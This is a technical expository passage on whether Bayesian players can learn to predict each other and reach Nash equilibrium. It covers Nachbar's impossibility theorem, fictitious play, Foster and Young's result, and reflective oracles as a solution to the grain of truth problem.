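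Payoffs give players a reason to exclude some evil twins but not others. In the coordination game above, Player 1 could reasonably dismiss an opponent who keeps choosing heads and getting nothing. In matching pennies, however, any best response to a pure strategy is an evil twin of it. A player who excluded evil twins there would rule out the opponents who play best against that strategy, which is hard to justify as prudent.

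Violating the symmetry condition does not necessarily remove the conflict. Suppose Player 1's subset contains the pure strategies that finite automata can play, and Player 2's contains those that Turing machines can play. This pair violates symmetry, but Nachbar notes that it is still inconsistent for any beliefs that make it learnable. Reflective oracles, the subject of the next section, avoid the conflict by dropping the pure-strategy requirement instead.

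### Fictitious play, an inconsistent model that often works

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player forecasts the opponent's next action by combining an initial guess with how often the opponent has played each action so far. This is equivalent to believing that the opponent tosses a coin of fixed but unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, the probability of heads on the next toss, after k heads in t periods, is (k + 1)/(t + 2).

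The set of such coin-tossing strategies is learnable and satisfies CSP, but it is not consistent unless a player has a weakly dominant action. An optimizing player chooses heads or tails according to the current forecast, so these choices depend on the history of play. Each player is therefore wrongly certain that the other's odds are fixed. Nachbar compares this to players who are each sure they are more sophisticated than their opponent.

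In matching pennies, suppose both players start with heads and repeat their last action whenever they are indifferent. Player 2 then plays tails from the second period through the seventh, while Player 1 switches from heads to tails in the fourth. In the long run, the frequencies of heads and tails approach one half, as in equilibrium. The players still do not learn to predict each other, because each forecasts nearly even odds while the other chooses a definite action.

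Players who optimize only approximately do better. They randomize when two actions are almost equally good, so their behaviour can approach the even odds that their opponents expect. *Belief Learning* reports that an approximately optimizing variant of fictitious play converges to approximate equilibrium in all zero-sum and common-interest games, among others. The model is still inconsistent, because no player uses fixed odds throughout. Nachbar therefore describes the theorem as a limit on building Bayesian models with certain properties, not as a result about convergence. Beliefs that fail the consistency test may still guide players to equilibrium, but the explanation cannot then be that the players anticipated each other's strategies.

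### Uncertain payoffs and exact indifference

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a different impossibility result that does not restrict which strategies players consider possible. They start from a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. They add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn once from a continuous distribution before play begins. Each player knows the distribution but sees only their own payoffs. Players may use any forecasting method based on observed actions, and they may be patient or impatient.

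In an informal version, Foster and Young replace the money in matching pennies with prizes such as ice cream and milk shakes, so neither player knows exactly how much the other values the prizes. Suppose both players care only about the current day. If both were certain to choose a particular action and both forecast well, one of them would knowingly choose to lose. So at least one of them must randomize. A player who optimizes exactly will randomize only if the two actions have exactly the same expected value.

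Suppose Player B expects Player A to choose heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if B's utilities for the four prizes satisfy one equation. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given date, so B can have made only finitely many forecasts, each with its own equation. Utilities drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy any of these equations with probability zero. B will therefore almost surely never be indifferent, and neither will A.

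Patient players are harder to analyze because they may also care how their current actions affect later play. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast well over a long stretch, both must expect to earn about zero, since the game is nearly zero-sum and each can guarantee roughly zero by tossing a coin. If either were predictable, the other would expect to earn more, so both must randomize throughout the stretch. This again requires an exact indifference that has probability zero.

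They conclude that if the payoff disturbances are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict and play does not come close to Nash equilibrium. "Learning to predict" means that the average squared forecast error tends to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. For any finite game with normally distributed disturbances, they prove the weaker result that failure has positive probability for almost all payoffs.

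The result applies to every belief, whereas Nachbar's applies only to beliefs and subsets that meet particular conditions. But it requires players to optimize exactly. A player who also randomizes when two actions are nearly equal in value does not need the improbable equation to hold, and Noguchi's construction shows that such players can reach approximate equilibrium even in these games. Nachbar's theorem still holds when players fall slightly short of optimizing.

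### Equilibrium in beliefs

Whether a prediction is correct also depends on how one describes the opponent's strategy. Nyarko (1998), in *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder*, made this point against Nachbar's 1997 theorem with two descriptions of repeated matching pennies. In one, each player tosses a fair coin every period. In the other, each player privately receives an infinite list of coin tosses before the game and follows it.

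In both cases, the players always forecast 1/2 and behave in the same way. Under the first description, each forecast is exactly right and the strategies are in equilibrium. Under the second, each player uses a pure strategy, every forecast is wrong by 1/2, and the strategies are not in equilibrium. Nyarko argues that a sound solution concept should not depend on a choice between descriptions that makes no difference to the players. Because the players' beliefs are the same under both descriptions but their "true" strategies are not, Nyarko concludes that economists should look for equilibrium in beliefs.

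The argument also makes Foster and Young's result less severe. Their players choose definite actions based on payoffs that their opponents cannot see, and those payoffs can serve as the private list. A player's choices may look random to an opponent who knows how they depend on payoffs but not what the payoffs are. *Belief Learning* therefore defines prediction in such games as forecasting as well as someone with only that knowledge could.

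Changing the definition does not remove Nachbar's conflict. He extended the theorem to games with uncertain payoffs, where a strategy specifies how a player would behave for each possible set of payoffs. Learnability, diversity and consistency conflict in those games too. In Nyarko's example, each player knows from the start how the other chooses actions. Their beliefs are in equilibrium before play begins, so the example does not explain how players with other beliefs would reach equilibrium.

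## Reflective oracles and the grain of truth problem

Under Nachbar's theorem, a large set of strategies can keep both learnability and consistency only by giving up some part of the diversity condition. Computer scientists found such a set while working on the grain of truth problem. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states the problem as finding a large class of strategies that contains the Bayesian players whose beliefs give positive probability to every strategy in the class. The problem is named after Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth condition.

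Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, listed the grain of truth problem as an open question in 2009. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal Bayesian agent that assumes its environment is computable. AIXI itself is not computable, so, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, it cannot consider the possibility that its environment contains another AIXI. Nachbar's player who allows for every computable pure strategy is in the same position, because such a player has no computable best response.

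The end-date strategies for the prisoner's dilemma solve the problem for one game and a very small class of strategies. Anyone looking for a larger class would naturally want it to include simple variants of its members, but Nachbar's results seemed to show that such a class would fail. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, recall that the impossibility theorems made Kalai and Lehrer's condition look hard or impossible to meet. By their count, it took 22 years to find a non-trivial class that met it.

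### How a reflective oracle answers

Suppose two players are programs, and each has a copy of the other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, Player 1's program runs Player 2's, which runs Player 1's again, and neither ever chooses an action. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to end this regress. A program with a reflective oracle can query the oracle about another program instead of running it.

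A query has three parts: a program T, an input x and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The program may toss coins and may itself query the oracle. In a repeated game, the input is the history so far. The oracle answers 1 or 0 according to two rules:

- If T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If T outputs 0 on input x with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is 0.

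If T outputs 1 with probability exactly p, neither rule applies, and the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about its own output, with threshold 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 1/2, the second rule would require the oracle always to answer 0, making q zero. If q were below 1/2, the first rule would require it always to answer 1, making q one. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with q = 1/2, so the program outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability.

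The rules also leave the oracle some freedom over programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the answers switch at a single cutoff in between, perhaps 0.4. This divides the missing probability of 0.2 between the two outputs. A program can locate the cutoff to any precision by trying one threshold after another, and then choose its action with the resulting probabilities. With the oracle's help, every program, including one that never stops, therefore defines a complete strategy.

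Computable players cannot list all the computable strategies because they cannot pick out the programs that always return an action. A reflective oracle removes the need to do so, and a list of all programs is then also a list of all the strategies that programs with the oracle can play.

An oracle that follows the rules for all programs at once does exist, though this is not obvious. The proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. John Nash had used the original, finite-dimensional theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

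### Best responses inside the class

Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and consider every strategy that a program with access to it can compute. This class contains all computable strategies, pure or randomizing, because a program need not use the oracle.

A player can give each program in the class a positive weight, usually larger for shorter programs, and forecast with the weighted average of their predictions. By Kuhn's theorem this forecasting rule is itself a strategy, and a program with the oracle can play it, so the rule also belongs to the class. The construction needs more care when the weights sum to less than one and a program can only approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues handle this case with a program that has access to its own code and queries the oracle about the probability it has already given to the history so far.

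The class also contains a best response to each such belief. Let V(H) and V(T) be the values of playing heads and tails now and continuing optimally, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A program with the oracle can calculate both values to any precision, because discounting makes the distant future unimportant. But if the values are exactly equal, a program that refines its estimates until it can tell which value is larger will never halt, so it will never choose an action.

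Leike and colleagues instead construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(H) − V(T) + 1)/2

and query the oracle about it with threshold 1/2. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.4, this probability is 0.6, so the oracle must answer 1 and the player chooses heads. If tails is worth more, the oracle must answer 0 and the player chooses tails. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomize, which costs nothing because both actions are optimal. The resulting strategy is an exact best response after every history.

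A player who always chose heads in a tie would also be optimal and would never randomize. But following that rule requires recognizing exact ties, which the player cannot do from the oracle's answers. Leike and colleagues note that pure best responses always exist but typically lie outside the class.

### Which of Nachbar's conditions fails

Leike's thesis checks the class against the conditions of Nachbar's theorem. The class is learnable, because a belief can give every strategy in it positive probability, and consistent, because it contains best responses. It also contains every computable modification of its members, including relabelled versions. But it fails the part of CSP that requires every strategy to have a pure counterpart, one that takes only actions the original plays with probability above some fixed ξ.

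Leike proves this with a diagonal argument. Number all the programs T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. In period t, the diagonal strategy queries the oracle on whether program Tₜ, given the history so far, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then plays the opposite of the answer. For any pure strategy in the class, some program on the list plays it, say T₅₀. In period 50 that program is certain to choose a particular action, so the oracle's answer is also certain, and the diagonal strategy is certain to choose the other action. Every pure strategy in the class therefore takes, at some point, an action that the diagonal strategy has no chance of taking.

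The evil twin argument still works for pure strategies. Each pure strategy in the class has an evil twin that is also in the class. In the games Nachbar's theorem covers, no pure strategy in the class is therefore a best response to a belief that lets the player learn to predict every strategy in the class. Any best response in the class to such a belief must randomize, which is optimal only if the player is exactly indifferent between the actions it randomizes over. In most models this indifference would be an unlikely coincidence, but a reflective oracle produces it systematically.

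To see how, suppose Player 2 in matching pennies tries to do the opposite of whatever Player 1 predicts. Player 2 asks the oracle whether Player 1's forecast of heads is above 1/2, then plays tails if the answer is 1 and heads if it is 0. An ordinary forecaster cannot predict such an opponent, but here the strategy belongs to the class, so Player 1 must learn it. Whenever the forecast is not exactly 1/2, Player 2 plays the action Player 1 thought less likely, which adds more than ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to Player 1's total forecast error. If Player 1's belief gives this strategy a probability of one in a million, the earlier bound of 13.8 on the expected total allows only about 20 such periods on average. In every other period, the forecast is exactly 1/2 and the oracle chooses Player 2's action at random.

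Leike gives a similar reply to Foster and Young, whose result depends on exact indifference having probability zero. The oracle's handling of programs that never halt affects the exact forecasts, so two actions can have exactly equal values. Leike also observes that the class is countable, so payoffs cannot be perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. This second point narrows the claim more than it answers the objection, because payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution are almost surely not computable, even with the oracle. The positive results therefore do not cover Foster and Young's games.

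### Convergence in known games

In 2016 Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately implies convergence for Bayesian players who use this class. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, later judged that it had neither correctly formulated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Leike and colleagues had focused on players who do not know the game, and had not explicitly constructed the class of strategies that the theorem needs. They had also wrongly claimed that players must know that their opponents are Bayesian.

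Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing proof for repeated games with computable payoffs and any finite number of players. Each player knows their own payoffs, observes everyone's actions, and starts with a separate belief about each opponent that covers the whole class. Each then plays a best response from the class. With probability one, for every ε > 0, there is a period after which play closely resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. Players do not need to know each other's payoffs or assume that their opponents optimize. In matching pennies, they end up close to tossing fair coins, although Bayesian optimization does not require them to randomize.

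A grain of truth does not lead to Nash equilibrium under every theory of rational choice. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to model players who predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such a player may treat its own choice as evidence about what similar players will do, so two identical copies can both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because each expects the other to make the same choice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their players converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, including beliefs about such similarities. Kalai and Lehrer's convergence to Nash equilibrium depends partly on the assumption that players regard their own choices as independent of their opponents'.

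### Players who do not know the game

Bayesian players can fail to reach equilibrium if they must also learn what game they are playing, even when their beliefs have a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the time and Player 2 one third. Either could win every period by responding to the other's pattern.

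Neither does so, because each thinks it very likely that any departure from the current pattern would lead to a payoff of 0 forever. As long as a player is earning something, it judges the risk not worth taking and so never tests the belief. A player who knew the game would know that this punishment is impossible, since tossing a coin guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2 per period.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by the hypotheses' current probabilities, plays for a while as if it were true, choosing optimally, and then draws again. Each stretch must be long enough to account for nearly all the discounted weight. With δ = 0.9, for example, 29 periods account for just over 95 percent of it. The random draws sometimes make the player try actions that a Bayesian optimizer would consider too dangerous.

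If all players use Thompson sampling over the environments that programs with the oracle can compute, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response tends to one, for every ε > 0. This holds in any computable game, repeated or not, even if the players don't know that they have opponents. The weights in the prior must sum to one, since otherwise the random draw of an environment may fail. Wyeth and colleagues added this condition, which the earlier proofs had overlooked.

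Leike applies this to matching pennies. Each player can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin, so each eventually expects at least 1/2 − ε. The two payoffs sum to 1, so neither can expect more than 1/2 + ε, and both must randomize almost evenly most of the time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the players may cooperate or defect forever, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

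This result depends on relaxing strict optimization. A player using Thompson sampling follows a randomly drawn hypothesis instead of playing a best response to their whole belief, so the result does not describe the optimizing players in Nachbar's theorem.

### What a shared oracle assumes

No computer can act as a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that one of these oracles is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses for each query that converges to the right answer. At stage k, the program has a table of approximate answers to the first k queries. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check the table for violations of the rules, then extends the table if it passes and backtracks if it fails. Because the answers converge, a computer can approximate the players' strategies, but nobody can tell when a particular answer or strategy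 is close to its final value.

The players must also share an oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues admit that this critical assumption is hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

Sharing an oracle matters because reflective oracles differ in how they treat programs that never stop. Wyeth and colleagues show that they can differ so much that, for any strategy, some reflective oracle lets a program play it. This includes the strategy that defeats a given player's forecasts in every period. A player who can learn everything computable with one oracle may therefore never learn to predict an opponent who uses another.

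A shared oracle may provide the coordination that Nachbar concluded players need before they start to learn. Wyeth and colleagues say the oracle selects "a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other, but they do not connect this with Nachbar's conclusion, so the comparison is an interpretation. It is supported by the fact that the oracle determines, before play begins, how programs will randomize when they are exactly indifferent, and an equilibrium in matching pennies depends on those probabilities.

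Sharing an oracle, though, requires much less specific coordination than Nachbar's equilibrium beliefs, which have to be tailored to each game. A single oracle works for every computable game. It gives the players a common way to resolve self-reference, but they still have to learn which of all the computable strategies their opponents are using. A complete explanation of how strangers reach equilibrium would also have to explain how they come to share an oracle.

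### Learning from incomplete models

Another approach is to allow hypotheses that describe the opponent incompletely. Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme in AI theory, represents a hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions, which can specify some features of the world and leave others open. For example, a player might hypothesize that Player 2 repeats in every even period their action from the period before, with no view about the odd periods. The player then chooses the strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, Player 1 could toss a coin in odd periods and copy Player 2's last action in even ones, for an expected average payoff of 1/2.

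The hypothesis needs to be right only about the even periods, which is a much weaker requirement than a grain of truth. But a good worst-case payoff is not evidence that players have learned about each other. For example, a player who tosses a coin in every period of matching pennies secures the best possible guarantee against an unrestricted opponent without learning anything. Whether infra-Bayesian players would converge to Nash equilibrium is therefore a separate question.

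*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a Bayesian forecaster with a reflective oracle can already learn from some incomplete models. The proof compares the forecaster with a hypothesis that follows a partial rule where it applies and copies the forecaster's predictions everywhere else. Since programs with the oracle can compute those predictions, the hypothesis belongs to the class that the forecaster learns. The copied predictions cancel out in the comparison, so the forecaster's total extra error where the rule applies has a bound that depends on the length of the rule's description.

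The forecaster therefore learns the pattern in the even periods, whether or not a program could generate the odd ones. Kusum notes that the standard version of Solomonoff's universal predictor, which does not use a reflective oracle, can fail to learn this simple pattern. The result suggests that players with different oracles could still learn the computable regularities in each other's play. It covers only prediction, and does not establish that the players' best responses would lead them to equilibrium.
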